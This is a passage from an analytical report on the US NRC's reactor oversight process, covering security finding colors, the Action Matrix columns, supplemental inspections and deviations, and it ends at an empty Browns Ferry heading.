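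The old method used worksheets that linked a deficiency to every part of an inspection procedure that the licensee had failed to meet. Two cases in 2022 persuaded the staff to replace it. In one, a member of the public entered a protected area through an unlocked door, and security officers responded immediately. Some NRC staff counted related weaknesses and considered the finding White, while others counted only factors directly tied to the deficiency and considered it Green. In the other, an inspector noticed that poor upkeep of a natural barrier could have let a vehicle bomb past, and the NRC first proposed a White finding. Both findings were finally rated Green, after work the staff considered out of proportion to the result.

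Under the new method, inspectors rate a deficiency on how easily an attacker could discover and exploit it and on how much it would weaken the plant's defense. The two ratings together determine the finding's color.

| Impact on the plant's defense | Exploitability level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Green | Green | Green |
| Medium | Green | Green | White |
| High | Green | White | Yellow |

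To rate exploitability, inspectors consider how long a faulty practice lasted, who could have noticed it, which people were involved and how much of the perimeter it affected. They average the levels that apply and round to the nearest whole number. They rate impact by the most serious criterion that applies. In one of the NRC's examples, a guard misses a firearm in a contractor's vehicle, and the escort inside the plant does not know about it. The vehicle belongs to an outsider, which is level III, and nobody could have predicted the lapse, which is level I, so the average is II. The impact is high because contraband entered the protected area. Together, these two ratings make the finding White.

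King reported a test on 35 earlier findings, including all those from 2024 that the staff had graded with the tools due for replacement. The new method gave the same color in 33 cases. It rated the other two White, and both concerned plants that had left the backup power for their security systems broken for over a year. The NRC had rated one of these Yellow after a loss of grid power cut all security power for several hours, and the other Green after an inspector found the fault before any blackout.

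That is a clear improvement in consistency, because the two licensees had made much the same mistake and only one happened to have a grid problem. The 33 matches are weaker evidence, because they only show agreement with an older method that the staff described as subjective.

Averaging also has a drawback, as the same backup power case shows. Three criteria applied: the fault affected more than three-quarters of the perimeter (level III), it had lasted for over a year (III), and people with access to the site could have discovered it (II). The average, 2.67, rounds to III. If the fault had lasted eleven months, the second rating would have been II, the average 2.33, and the finding Green, even though an attacker could have cut the power and entered unseen on any day in that period. The NRC defends averaging as more realistic because features that make a weakness hard to discover can offset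 others that make it easy to exploit.

No public part of the baseline security process leads directly to a Red finding. The NRC keeps its processes for cybersecurity and force-on-force exercises secret. This hardly matters for most security findings because their significance is low. In 2025, the NRC conducted 156 security inspections at power plants and reported 59 findings of very low significance and two escalated enforcement actions.

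The Commission never voted on King's paper. In June 2025, *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (Gavrilas, 2025) had requested other changes to the oversight program, and in ruling on that paper the Commission decided that staff no longer need its approval to change how they determine significance. The staff therefore withdrew King's proposal, as *Staff Requirements Memorandum SECY-25-0087* (Safford, 2026) recorded on June 11. They only had to inform the commissioners' offices before the new method took effect on July 9. Staff can now correct a bad threshold more quickly. They can also decide, without a vote by the commissioners, which failures count as White or Yellow and therefore which ones lead to a stronger response.

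### Appendix M and structured judgment

The NRC uses Appendix M of Manual Chapter 0609, *Significance Determination Process Using Qualitative Criteria*, for findings that fit neither a risk model nor a written rule. Analysts first estimate the worst plausible risk from the figures they have. Managers then weigh factors such as the remaining layers of defense, the loss of safety margin, the extent of the fault and the chance that operators would have recovered from it, and record how each factor influenced the finding's color.

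The NRC does not let decision makers use Appendix M merely because the result of another method seems too high or too low. In that case they must accept the color and ask for an exception to the normal Action Matrix response, which makes the departure open. Without this restriction, they could avoid an awkward result by switching to a method that allows more judgment.

The staff once tried to combine the factors in Appendix M more formally and quantitatively. The NRC dropped that plan after feedback from its own staff and outsiders, partly because analysts were using the appendix less often, and instead set clearer conditions for using it. Inspectors had not used the appendix for security findings because they believed it did not apply to them. The 2026 rules allow this use, but the NRC expects it to be rare and limited to unusual and substantial failures of a plant's defense.

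### Uncertain models and sharp boundaries

The main technical objection is that the colors suggest more precision than the models can provide. In the invented example, the pump B finding is Green after three days and White after three days and two hours. If the true risk could be three times higher or lower than the estimate, the 30-day result could be anywhere from 3.3 × 10⁻⁶, which is White, to 3.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is well into Yellow. Models can also leave out whole types of failure, such as an operator mistakenly taking a harmful action that nobody foresaw.

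The NRC accepts that even a detailed model is only an approximation. It calls its models "thinking frameworks", valuable mainly for the insight they give into how a plant works, and describes its decisions as risk-informed, meaning that staff consider other evidence besides the model's numerical result. It also argues that it can tolerate more uncertainty when assessing findings than in licensing. A license change may affect a plant's risk for decades, while a finding usually concerns a fault that the licensee has already corrected, and its color mainly determines how much the NRC will inspect.

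This is a reasonable defense of using rough estimates to direct inspectors. An unnecessary White finding uses some inspection time, and the licensee must still fix the fault after a mistaken Green. The defense is less convincing for Yellow and Red findings, which have larger consequences for a licensee, as at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama (discussed later). The NRC could reduce the problem by publishing the range of the estimate with each color, so that readers could tell a borderline White from a clear one.

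The NRC's test of objectivity is also narrower than it sounds, because it only requires that different people reach the same color from the same conditions and assumptions. In contested cases, people usually disagree about the assumptions, and software that gives consistent results from the same inputs cannot settle which inputs are right.

Another objection is that a finding's color reflects how much danger a deficiency created, not how careless the licensee was. One skipped step on pump B can be Green or Red, depending on when somebody notices the shut valve. A plant with a third pump might get a Green for a lapse that would be Yellow at a plant without one. The NRC designed the process this way, and it helps the agency concentrate on the most dangerous conditions. But it also makes the colors a weaker guide to how well a plant is run, which is what the NRC uses them to judge when it combines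 them in the Action Matrix.

### Negotiation and delay

The NRC insists that its exchange with the licensee before a final decision is not a negotiation. The exchange can look like bargaining because licensees know their plants better than the NRC does, employ their own risk analysts and have good reason to want a lower color. But the staff alone are responsible for the color. They must consider what the licensee submits but need not agree with it, and they do not need "proof" of every assumption. The NRC's *Best Available Information Decision Guide* (2024), which the staff presented that year, is a one-page list of considerations to help them decide whether new information improves on what they already know.

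These safeguards leave the decision with the staff, but they don't ensure that the staff receive balanced evidence. Almost everything a licensee volunteers at this stage is likely to support a lower color, and only licensees can file a formal appeal. Outside experts could argue for a higher one, but the NRC has restricted public access to its plant-specific models since the September 11 attacks. The agency concedes that this has made it harder for the public to discuss the risk at particular plants. It would help to know how often conferences lower a color and how often they raise one. If they almost always lowered it, the staff's first estimates could be deliberately cautious, or licensees could be good at wearing the staff down.

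Of the objections to the process, delay is the easiest to measure. The process should keep pace with the quarterly updates of the Action Matrix, but the 255-day target is nearly three quarters long, so a plant can remain in a better column for months while the NRC decides whether it belongs there. The NRC has told its staff to stop refining an analysis once more work would make it late, acknowledge the remaining uncertainty and decide on the best information available. It has found that the effort spent on further reviews is often out of proportion to the final color and the extra inspection that follows.

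The delay does less harm than it might because the licensee must fix the pump immediately, whatever the finding's final color. But the NRC does not check whether the licensee understands why the pump failed until the supplemental inspection, which comes later. Until then, the same weakness may keep causing faults elsewhere in the plant.

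## Turning findings and indicators into an NRC response: the Action Matrix

Each color describes one problem, so the NRC combines all of a plant's current colors in the Action Matrix to decide how closely to oversee the whole plant. Manual Chapter 0305, NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2023), gives the rules, and NRC's *Technical Basis for Assessment* (2023) gives the staff's reasons for them.

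### The five columns

The NRC calls each finding or indicator in the matrix an input. It groups the seven cornerstones into three strategic performance areas. Reactor safety covers initiating events, mitigating systems, barrier integrity and emergency preparedness. Radiation safety has one cornerstone for the public and one for workers, and the third area contains only security.

| Column | Entry condition | Who meets the licensee | Inspection | Formal action |
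|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee Response | All inputs Green | No special meeting | Baseline | None |
| 2. Regulatory Response | One or two White inputs in a strategic performance area | Branch chief or division director | Baseline and procedure 95001 | None beyond the extra inspection |
| 3. Degraded Performance | A degraded cornerstone (three White inputs or one Yellow), or three White inputs in one strategic performance area | Head of the regional office | Baseline and procedure 95002 | None beyond the extra inspection; possible meeting with the commissioners after three years |
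| 4. Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone | Two degraded cornerstones, one repetitive degraded cornerstone, two Yellow inputs or one Red | Executive director for operations, the NRC's top staff official, or a deputy | Baseline and procedure 95003 | Confirmatory action letter; possibly a demand for information or an order; meeting with the commissioners, normally within six months |
| 5. Unacceptable Performance | The NRC judges overall performance unacceptable | Executive director for operations or a deputy | Under the separate process for shutdown plants | Shutdown order; meeting with the commissioners |

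A degraded cornerstone becomes repetitive when it has been degraded for more than five quarters in a row and the plant has at least one other White input in any cornerstone. A plant stays in Column 4 until the NRC has checked that the licensee did what it promised in the confirmatory action letter, even if every input has closed.

The NRC also expects more from the licensee with each successive column. In Column 2 the licensee must work out what caused each problem. In Column 3 it must also look for causes the problems share and consider whether the plant's safety culture contributed. In Column 4 it needs an improvement plan, and outsiders must assess its safety culture.

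Because the NRC counts White inputs separately in each strategic performance area, a plant could have six of them, two in each area, and still be in Column 2. Counting them separately fits the idea that problems in related cornerstones are more likely to share a cause. But a weak corrective action program could cause problems in all three areas, and the matrix would then show three sets of apparently isolated problems.

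Outsiders cannot always tell why a plant is in its column. When security findings or indicators contribute to the placement, the NRC discloses in its public letters that the plant has at least one greater-than-Green security input, but not the number or color of those inputs. The staff recognized that this secrecy removed some of the public pressure on licensees, so when security problems move a plant to a higher column, the NRC notifies the state governor and, from Column 3 upward, the Department of Homeland Security and Congress.

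### How long an input counts

The NRC enters a finding in the matrix only when its color is final, but counts it from the first day of the quarter in which inspectors presented the problem to the licensee, usually at the exit meeting that ends an inspection. An indicator counts from the first day of the quarter that its data cover. If the licensee appeals a finding's color, the finding still counts until the NRC changes the color.

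An input counts until the licensee passes the required supplemental inspection, rather than for a fixed time, and stops counting on the date of that inspection's exit meeting. To apply this rule to indicators, the NRC opens a companion finding of the same color whenever an indicator leaves Green. The companion finding stays open even if the indicator returns to Green the next quarter. It can close while the indicator is still White, because old scrams remain in the yearly count after the licensee has dealt with their causes.

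The Commission approved these rules in March 2023. Until then, a finding counted for at least four quarters, however quickly the licensee fixed the problem. The original designers wanted a finding to count until the next inspection of the same subject, which might be a year away. They also wanted it to overlap with later findings so that a pattern would show. The staff argued for the change because it rewards licensees that prepare promptly for the supplemental inspection.

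Suppose a plant has a White finding in January, passes the inspection in May, and has two more White findings in the same area in October. Under the old rule, all three overlap in the last quarter of the year, and the plant enters Column 3. Under the new rule, the first has closed, so the plant is in Column 2. Three significant lapses in ten months may mean the licensee is better at fixing problems than at preventing them, though it deserves credit for the quick repair. The number of overlapping inputs under the new rule also depends partly on how fast the NRC and the licensee can arrange an inspection.

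The NRC tightened its rule for indicators at the same time. Previously, it stopped counting an indicator together with other inputs once the indicator returned to Green, although the plant stayed in its column until it passed the inspection.

If one event leads to a significant finding and also pushes an indicator over its threshold, the staff recalculate the indicator without the event so that the NRC doesn't overreact. In the scram example, four scrams in 8,000 hours gave a White rate of 3.5. If one of them also led to a White finding, the remaining three would give a rate of 2.6, which is Green, so only the finding would count. If the rate had stayed White without that scram, both would have counted.

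The other rule concerns old design errors. A licensee that voluntarily rechecks decades-old calculations may discover a serious mistake that is weak evidence of how it runs the plant today. Counting such a finding in the matrix would give licensees good reason not to look, so the NRC leaves it out if routine checks would probably have missed the error and the licensee corrects it within a reasonable time. The NRC still performs the supplemental inspection that matches the finding's color.

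### Six quarters at an invented plant

The plant with two emergency feedwater pumps has a bad year and a half. All of its problems are in the reactor safety area.

| Quarter | What happens | Inputs that count during the quarter | Column, once all colors are final | Column listed on the quarter's last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fourth scram in a year turns the scram indicator White | 1 White | 2 | 1 |
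| 2 | Inspectors present the finding about pump B, shut off for 30 days | 2 White | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | The licensee passes the inspection on the scrams in August; inspectors present an emergency preparedness finding in September | 3 White | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | The NRC makes both findings final as White in November | 2 White | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | Inspectors present a finding about a diesel that had a wrong part for a year; the licensee passes the inspection on the White findings in March | 2 White, 1 Yellow | 3 | 1 |
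| 6 | The NRC makes the diesel finding final as Yellow in April; the licensee passes another inspection in June | 1 Yellow | 3 until June, then 1 | 1 |

Backdating puts the plant in Column 3 for the third quarter. The scram input closed in August, before inspectors had presented the emergency preparedness problem. But the new finding counts from July 1, when the scram input was still open, so three White inputs overlapped. The plant stays in Column 3 in the fourth quarter, with only two White inputs, because it has not yet passed the Column 3 inspection.

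The plant belonged in Column 3 at the end of three quarters but was listed there at the end of only one. At the end of the other two, the NRC was still deciding on a color. The licensee widened the gap by quickly passing the supplemental inspections, which closed the only inputs the public could see. This example depends on tight timing, since a slower inspection of the scrams would have kept the plant in Column 2 through September. Backdating corrects the record and ensures that the NRC eventually does the right inspection, but it doesn't inform people near the plant any earlier.

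A second Yellow finding in the fifth quarter would have moved the plant straight to Column 4. The plant would also have moved there if the first Yellow finding had stayed open into a sixth quarter and the plant had then had another White input.

### Why a Red finding does not close a plant

A single Red input, the most serious color, puts a plant in Column 4 of the Action Matrix. A plant can keep running in that column, but not in Column 5.

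The color measures how dangerous one condition was, and a single skipped step can be enough for Red, as with pump B. But Column 5 depends on whether the NRC still has reasonable assurance that the licensee can and will run the plant safely. The manual's examples of lost assurance include repeated serious violations, a plant that no longer matches its approved design in several important ways, and managers who repeatedly fail to stop known problems from returning.

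The NRC therefore normally uses the Column 4 inspection to find out how extensive a plant's problems are before it considers Column 5, although it can act sooner. Every quarter, the staff must consider whether a Column 4 plant's performance has become unacceptable and record their conclusion.

The designers tried to write objective criteria for Column 5 but gave up because they could find no measures reliable enough to show that a licensee had become unacceptable. Senior managers still make the decision subjectively, so the most severe response in the process depends on the kind of judgment that critics disliked in the Watch List. The NRC argues, fairly, that the colored inputs and published examples at least make the decision easier to understand. A numerical trigger for closing a plant would also be risky, because a few disputed assumptions can greatly change an input's color. But without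 one, neither a licensee in Column 4 nor the plant's neighbors can know in advance exactly what would lead to a shutdown order.

### Plants in extended shutdown

The matrix works poorly for a plant that is shut down with serious problems. Several indicators mean little when the reactor isn't running, and the main question is whether the plant is ready to restart. The NRC handles these cases under Manual Chapter 0350, a separate process that replaces the normal quarterly and annual assessments.

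A plant can enter this process if it is in Column 4 or 5 or has had a significant event. It must also be under a regulatory hold, such as an NRC order, and have shut down or committed to shut down to address the problems. NRC managers must also decide that the process is appropriate. A licensee that voluntarily shuts down its plant for repairs may therefore stay in Column 4. A plant in Column 5 always enters the process, because the NRC has ordered it to stop operating.

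An oversight panel then takes charge. The NRC continues baseline inspections where practicable and adds special inspections from a restart checklist. When the licensee has met the conditions for restart, the regional administrator issues a letter authorizing it. If the NRC had issued an order, the executive director or the Commission may also have to approve. The panel decides when the plant returns to the normal matrix. For up to two years after that, the regional office can keep some of the closer oversight used in Columns 3 and 4.

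The printed matrix includes a sixth column for this process, but only for comparison. A plant in that column isn't necessarily worse than one in Column 4. Another chapter, 0375, covers plants shut down for reasons unrelated to performance.

### Moving the boundary of Column 3

In the original matrix, two White inputs in the same cornerstone moved a plant into Column 3. In June 2003 the Commission asked the staff to consider raising the number to three, and the staff advised against it. In 2015 the staff found no documented technical basis for treating two White inputs as equal to one Yellow. After a risk analysis and a review of past supplemental inspections, they concluded in SECY-15-0108 that three were a closer match. The Commission approved the change that December.

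A rough calculation with the color scale partly supports the staff. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the White band is an increase in core damage frequency of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ a year. Two such findings add up to 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ and three to 9.5 × 10⁻⁶, just short of Yellow. But it takes ten to equal a finding in the middle of the Yellow band. Risk alone could therefore justify almost any number from two to ten, and many White inputs have no calculated risk value. The better argument for a low number is that repeated White inputs in one cornerstone suggest a common weakness, whatever their total risk.

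The staff also narrowed the definition of a repetitive degraded cornerstone, which leads to Column 4. At first, two White inputs or one Yellow in a cornerstone for five quarters were enough. In 2009, after problems at the Palo Verde plant, the staff also required three White inputs in at least one of those quarters, so that two lingering indicators could not move a plant into Column 4. In 2014, without asking the Commission, they extended the period to more than five quarters because regional offices had trouble finishing the Column 3 inspection in time. This change gives a licensee three more months before its plant can enter Column 4.

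The upper columns became harder to enter, but the consequences of being in them grew. Under the original matrix, a regional administrator could handle the meeting with a Column 4 licensee, and the commissioners did not have to meet the company. The NRC added the safety culture assessments in 2006 and the meeting with the commissioners in 2007. Comparing the number of plants in each column over the years can be misleading because the criteria for entering the columns changed. A plant with two White findings in one cornerstone was in Column 3 in 2014 and would be in Column 2 today.

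### Why Green findings do not add up

No number of Green findings moves a plant out of Column 1, because the Commission decided in 1999 against adding up small problems. Under the old system, the NRC had sometimes combined several low-level violations into a more serious one, according to the agency's history of the process, and critics had complained about this.

The practical case for the rule is strong. The NRC does not calculate the risk of most Green findings, so it has no figures to add. A total would also bring back the bias against heavily inspected plants and give licensees reason to fight every Green finding. Some might become less eager to look for their own mistakes, which the Commission specifically wanted to avoid.

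The case against it is that small faults can combine. Suppose poor maintenance at the invented plant raises the chance that pump A fails from 2% to 2.8% for a full year. That adds 0.6 × 0.008 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 9.6 × 10⁻⁷ to the core damage frequency, so the finding is Green. An unrelated error does the same to pump B, and that finding is also Green. But with both pumps affected, the increase is 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, which is White and more than the sum of the two separate increases. If one faulty procedure had caused both problems, the analyst would have counted them together. Because the errors are separate, the NRC records two Green findings and the plant stays in Column 1.

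Before each annual review, NRC staff check two years of findings for trends in subjects such as engineering, procedures and the corrective action program. An unusually high number in one subject can lead inspectors to choose different samples or examine the trend more closely, but it cannot move the plant to another column of the Action Matrix. This seems a sensible compromise, since a cluster of Green findings justifies closer inspection but is a poor basis for a penalty. It works less well now that the NRC no longer documents many of the smaller problems and inspectors have fewer hours to follow up trends.

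### Cross-cutting issues

When the NRC has assigned enough Green findings to the same cross-cutting area, it also identifies what it calls a theme. Under the 2023 rules, 20 findings in human performance or 12 in problem identification and resolution within a year are enough. So are six that share a narrower aspect, such as failure to follow procedures. Inspectors stopped assigning aspects in 2026, so the staff can no longer apply the six-finding test as written.

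The threshold is much lower for problems with workers' willingness to raise safety concerns. One finding is enough if the problem affected more than one person. A "chilling effect" letter, in which the NRC warns a licensee that its workers may be afraid to speak up, is also enough.

The NRC checks for themes twice a year and mentions any it finds in its letters to the licensee. If the same theme appears three times in a row, the NRC opens a cross-cutting issue. For workers' concerns it normally waits for a fourth time, since trust takes longer to rebuild. Each review covers twelve months, so the third shares no findings with the first, and by then the licensee has had similar problems for two full years. The NRC can then ask for a written response, a meeting or a safety culture assessment. If the issue persists, senior NRC officials can meet the company's board of directors, but none of these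 steps changes the plant's column.

Severe corrosion of the reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant, led to a Red finding and shook the designers' confidence that the colors would reveal a weak safety culture in time. In 2004 the Commission approved more attention to safety culture, and the staff wrote formal criteria for cross-cutting issues. Ten years later the staff reviewed the results and concluded that these issues had not been a precursor to decline and that the process was not worth the resources it required. They raised the threshold for an aspect from four findings to six and dropped subjective questions that regional offices had answered inconsistently.

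The review is a good reason not to move plants between columns on this basis, but it does not show that culture is unimportant. Licensees that responded to the NRC's letters may have avoided the predicted decline, which would weaken the correlation. The NRC's regions also applied the old criteria so unevenly that the results may have reflected regional habits as much as plant culture. The staff found that plants with demonstrably poor performance would still have met the higher threshold of six, so poor plants did collect many such findings, but apparently too late to serve as a warning.

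### When the NRC departs from the matrix

The NRC can give a plant more or less oversight than its column requires, which it calls a deviation. The regional office proposes it in a memorandum, the head of the reactor office at headquarters must agree, and the executive director for operations approves it. The executive director tells the commissioners, and the NRC publishes the memorandum. Requiring the executive director's approval addresses an old source of inconsistency, the regional administrators' veto over the Watch List.

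The NRC's *ROP Action Matrix Deviations* lists 23 deviations between 2000 and March 2021. The true number may be 22, because two entries for Davis-Besse appear to describe the same extension. Six deviations reduced the NRC's response and the rest increased it. Six of the increases were at Indian Point in New York, where the NRC kept renewing its extra oversight because of contaminated groundwater and other problems.

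The largest reduction was at Waterford 3 in Louisiana in July 2006. The plant had a Red indicator for the unavailability of one safety system and a Yellow for another, which together placed it in Column 4. The NRC treated it as a Column 1 plant because the actual risk was at a Green level. Both indicators were of the older type that the Mitigating System Performance Index had just replaced. Applying the matrix strictly would have led to a large inspection because of a measurement error.

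The decision on the Monticello plant in Minnesota was less clear-cut. A Yellow finding had kept the plant in Column 3 since the second quarter of 2013, and it passed the inspection that closed the finding in December 2014. In the same quarter it received a greater-than-Green security finding. Because the two findings overlapped, the plant met the definition of a repetitive degraded cornerstone and should have gone to Column 4. The executive director put it in Column 2 instead because inspectors had seen no sign of broad problems. That was probably the right result, but it shows that managers will override the rule on repeated problems when they trust the licensee's recovery.

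The deviations that increased oversight show a weakness in how the matrix treats culture. At Salem and Hope Creek in 2004, the NRC used a deviation because workers were reluctant to raise safety concerns, and it renewed the deviation a year later. It also used deviations at San Onofre in California in 2010, over persistent human errors, uncorrected problems and a sharp rise in allegations, and at Palisades in 2012, partly over safety culture. In each case, NRC managers thought the plant needed more oversight than the colors of its findings and indicators justified. Deviations let them add that oversight, but only when someone in the regional office was willing to argue for it.

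The list has no deviations after February 2015. One explanation is that the NRC has turned several past exceptions into ordinary rules. The extra oversight for plants leaving Column 4 or an extended shutdown grew out of deviations at Cooper, Indian Point and Davis-Besse. The NRC also no longer requires a deviation for additional inspections of a technical problem that the licensee's performance did not cause. It had needed one in 2012 for the deteriorating concrete at Seabrook in New Hampshire.

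## Supplemental inspection and the return to normal oversight

A plant that has left Column 1 returns only after NRC inspectors are satisfied that the licensee understands what went wrong and has addressed it. The inspectors follow procedure 95001 in Column 2, 95002 in Column 3 and 95003 in Column 4. In all three, the licensee investigates its own failure and the inspectors then examine the investigation, verifying more of it themselves in the higher columns.

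In May 2026 the NRC changed how it decides which supplemental inspection procedure a plant receives. Until then, enough overlapping White inputs could put a plant in Column 3 or even Column 4. Under the revised chapter, a plant enters Column 3 only with a Yellow input and Column 4 only with several Yellow inputs or one Red. Any number of White inputs alone now leaves a plant in Column 2. Under these rules, the hypothetical plant that spent its third and fourth quarters in Column 3 would have stayed in Column 2 until the Yellow finding about its diesel.

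White findings that the licensee identified itself no longer count in the matrix. A plant with only such findings stays in Column 1, and inspectors review its evaluation as one of their yearly problem-resolution samples. The Commission ordered this follow-up when it ruled on SECY-25-0045. The change gives licensees a good reason to look for their own faults. But a pump disabled for 30 days was just as dangerous whoever noticed it, and inspectors may learn just as much from the lapse about how the plant is run.

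### Column 2: testing the licensee's explanation

NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026) requires inspectors to challenge the licensee's investigation enough to judge whether it found the right causes. They do not have to repeat the investigation, but they must do more than confirm that it took place.

The main test is whether the licensee found a root cause. A root cause is one that the licensee can realistically correct and without which the problem would not have happened. Correcting it would prevent the same and similar problems. The procedure lists common mistakes, such as renaming the effect as a cause or treating the violation of a requirement as the cause. Investigators should keep asking why until they reach causes beyond the licensee's control. For example, lightning cannot be a root cause because nobody at the plant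 can stop it, but a failure to prepare for it can be.

The White finding about pump B concerns a shut valve that disabled the pump for 30 days. Suppose the licensee finds that the step for reopening the valve was on a separate page, and that the colleague who should have checked the valve signed the form without looking. These are better candidates for the root cause than "the worker skipped a step," which only restates the violation, because the licensee can change the form and the way it supervises checks.

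The licensee must then look beyond pump B. It assesses the extent of condition by checking whether other valves are in the wrong position, and the extent of cause by checking whether other procedures have the same layout and whether people elsewhere sign for checks they have not made. The second search is harder, but it might find a weakness before it disables something else.

Inspectors also ask why nobody caught the problem sooner and whether it had happened before. If the licensee retrained one worker after a similar mistake two years ago, it has to explain why that did not work. The NRC warns that licensees overuse training and procedure changes as remedies, and tells inspectors to consider whether changing the equipment would be better. Each root cause normally needs at least one corrective action to prevent a repeat, and the licensee must decide how to measure whether it worked.

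For plants in Column 2, inspectors ask whether a weakness in safety culture could reasonably have been a cause and, if so, whether the licensee considered it. They do not assess the safety culture themselves.

The NRC expects the inspection to take 16 to 40 hours for one White issue and 80 to 120 hours for two. That adds at most roughly 3% to 10% to the yearly baseline inspection hours at a two-reactor site, so the inspection itself is a minor consequence. The larger estimate dates from 2016, after the Commission let plants with two White inputs in one cornerstone stay in Column 2 but wanted inspectors to spend more time looking for a shared cause. A plant can now have three or more White inputs and stay in Column 2, but the procedure gives no estimate for that case.

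### Closing a finding on the strength of a plan

A licensee may pass the inspection before it has finished the repairs. Redesigning a system can take years, and keeping a plant in Column 2 all that time would make little sense if the plan is sound. Inspectors therefore examine the finished actions and how they were carried out, but review only the plan and completion date for unfinished ones.

The weakness of relying on promised actions is that the NRC has to check later that they were completed. The agency's Inspector General audited this follow-up in 2019, and at least one staff member had filed a formal dissent about supplemental inspections. Telson (2020), in *IP 95001 "Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 Inputs"*, listed both among the reasons for revising the procedure and called for enough rigor before the NRC closes a White issue or holds one open. Since October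 2020, inspectors have had to record the planned actions and their dates so that the agency can schedule a follow-up.

Under the NRC's supplemental inspection program, inspectors use later baseline inspections to check any actions they could not verify during the supplemental inspection. This was reasonable when the baseline program was larger, but since the 2026 cuts, inspectors have had to fit these checks into fewer hours.

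### Column 3: checking independently

A Yellow input triggers the procedure in the NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 3 (Degraded Performance) Inputs* (2021). It repeats most of the questions from Column 2, but inspectors must also sample other equipment and programs to test the licensee's conclusions about extent of condition and extent of cause, and decide for themselves whether safety culture contributed.

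If safety culture contributed to the problem and the licensee failed to recognize this, the NRC can ask for an independent safety culture assessment. Employees from the company's other plants can still count as independent if they have no responsibility for the areas under review.

An NRC risk analyst may also add up the risks of findings that overlapped in time, which the Action Matrix never does. The analyst leaves out findings that did not overlap, because including them would exaggerate the risk.

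### Column 4: examining the whole organization

In Column 4, the inspectors' first task is to decide whether the plant can safely keep running. NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 4 (Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone) Inputs* (2022) requires a quick preliminary inspection for this purpose before the full one, unless inspectors can already decide from a recent inspection. The NRC need not wait for the licensee to complete its own evaluation.

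Most of the team must come from headquarters or other regions. These inspectors did not oversee the plant while it declined, so they should be readier to criticize both the licensee and their colleagues. One of the inspection's objectives is to determine whether the NRC noticed the decline and responded properly.

The team examines every main aspect of the strategic performance area in which the plant had poor results. For reactor safety, that means design, human performance, procedures, equipment, the positions of valves and switches, and emergency readiness. Inspectors choose one or more safety systems, walk them down, and check whether they can still perform their functions after modifications. They test whether shift crews can carry out the emergency plan. They also examine how managers divide money between repairs and other work, and whether employees can object to a technical decision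 and get an answer.

The culture assessment is also stricter. Assessors from outside the licensee's organization must conduct one, and the NRC then evaluates it and conducts its own. The NRC can rely on the outside assessors' results instead of doing its own assessment only after validating their method and work. Skipping its own assessment without that validation would be a deviation from the Action Matrix.

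A response this large makes sense if the plant's bad results come from a wider problem. The NRC cannot know in advance whether they do, because a problem with one piece of equipment can produce a Red finding. A broad inspection is expensive, but a narrow one could not show whether the problem extends beyond what the NRC has already found.

### Failing the inspection

If the licensee does not meet every objective, the input stays open. The inspectors explain their concerns in the report, and the NRC schedules another inspection. The licensee is not fined or automatically moved to a higher column. The main penalty is delay, because the open input can overlap with a new one. A licensee that explains a Yellow finding poorly therefore risks moving to Column 4 if it receives a second Yellow.

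A performance indicator can keep getting worse after the licensee passes the supplemental inspection. If inspectors approved remedies that the plant has not yet put in place, a few more scrams may not be surprising, and the regional office can wait. If the scrams continue after the remedies are in place, inspectors can examine why, and the office should consider citing the licensee for inadequate corrective action. The plant returns to a higher level of oversight if the indicator reaches Yellow.

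### Confirmatory action letters

A licensee must satisfy the confirmatory action letter before its plant can leave Column 4. The letter records the commitments in the improvement plan and identifies the actions that will justify the plant's return to normal oversight. The NRC wants these actions to be as clear and objective as possible, and inspectors normally make several visits to verify them.

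The agency also considers whether new events reveal the same weaknesses and whether the improvement has lasted. It acknowledges that real improvement usually takes longer than several quarters, so it deliberately makes the exit slow. Afterward, the regional office can continue some extra oversight for up to two years, including up to 200 hours of inspection.

A letter of this kind suits a problem that no single measurement can describe. Its value depends on the commitments it contains. A commitment to replace 12 valves by June is easy to verify, but it may have little to do with why the plant neglected them. Improving accountability is closer to the cause, but much harder to check.

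### How often plants leave Column 1

*Reactor Performance* (2024), published by the antinuclear group Beyond Nuclear, contains David Lochbaum's record of the average column of 106 reactors from the last quarter of 2000 to the last quarter of 2023. The overall average was 1.22, so reactors spent at least 78% of the time in Column 1. They spent at most about 11% of the time in Column 3 or above, and about 7% in Column 4 or above, because each quarter in those columns raises the average more than a quarter in Column 2 does.

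Almost every reactor left Column 1 at some point. Only LaSalle Unit 1 in Illinois and Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia, which joined the process late, had an average column of 1.00. A single quarter in Column 2 raises the average over 93 quarters to 1.01, so Catawba Unit 1 in South Carolina, which averaged 1.01, apparently left for just one quarter.

| Reactor | Average column |
|---|---|
| Fort Calhoun | 2.28 |
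| Kewaunee, Point Beach 1 and Davis-Besse | 1.76 |
| Perry | 1.72 |
| Pilgrim | 1.69 |
| Browns Ferry 1 | 1.60 |
| Arkansas Nuclear One 1 | 1.56 |
| Arkansas Nuclear One 2 | 1.49 |
| All reactors | 1.22 |

These averages are a crude measure. An average of 1.60 could mean that a reactor spent 60% of the time in Column 2 or 20% in Column 4, and the entry rules changed during the period. Only Fort Calhoun in Nebraska has an average above 2, which shows that it must have gone past Column 2. Lochbaum pointed to its shutdown from April 2011 to December 2013 as proof that the process can keep a failing plant closed. San Onofre Unit 3 in California ranks 15th best at 1.06, although the NRC was worried enough about that site in 2010 to add oversight through a deviation.

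On August 2, 2017, NRC's *Action Matrix* listed 80 reactors in Column 1, 16 in Column 2, none in Column 3 and three in Column 4. The average was 1.25, close to the long-run figure. All 16 reactors in Column 2 had a single input. One of them, Salem Unit 2, remained there more than a year after its fourth scram turned the indicator White. At the time, the NRC kept every finding open for at least four quarters, so some of these reactors were probably in Column 2 only because that period had not ended.

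V.C. Summer in South Carolina entered Column 2 more recently. According to *NRC issues white safety finding to V.C. Summer* (Marlin, 2026), a post on a nuclear workers' forum, the plant had done no preventive maintenance since 2017 on a linkage that controls the steam-driven emergency feedwater pump. The linkage jammed, and the pump ran too fast and tripped during a test in 2025. The post, written in mid-July 2026, at least six months after the test, reports that the NRC had finalized the finding as White.

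### Browns Ferry: one valve and a Red finding

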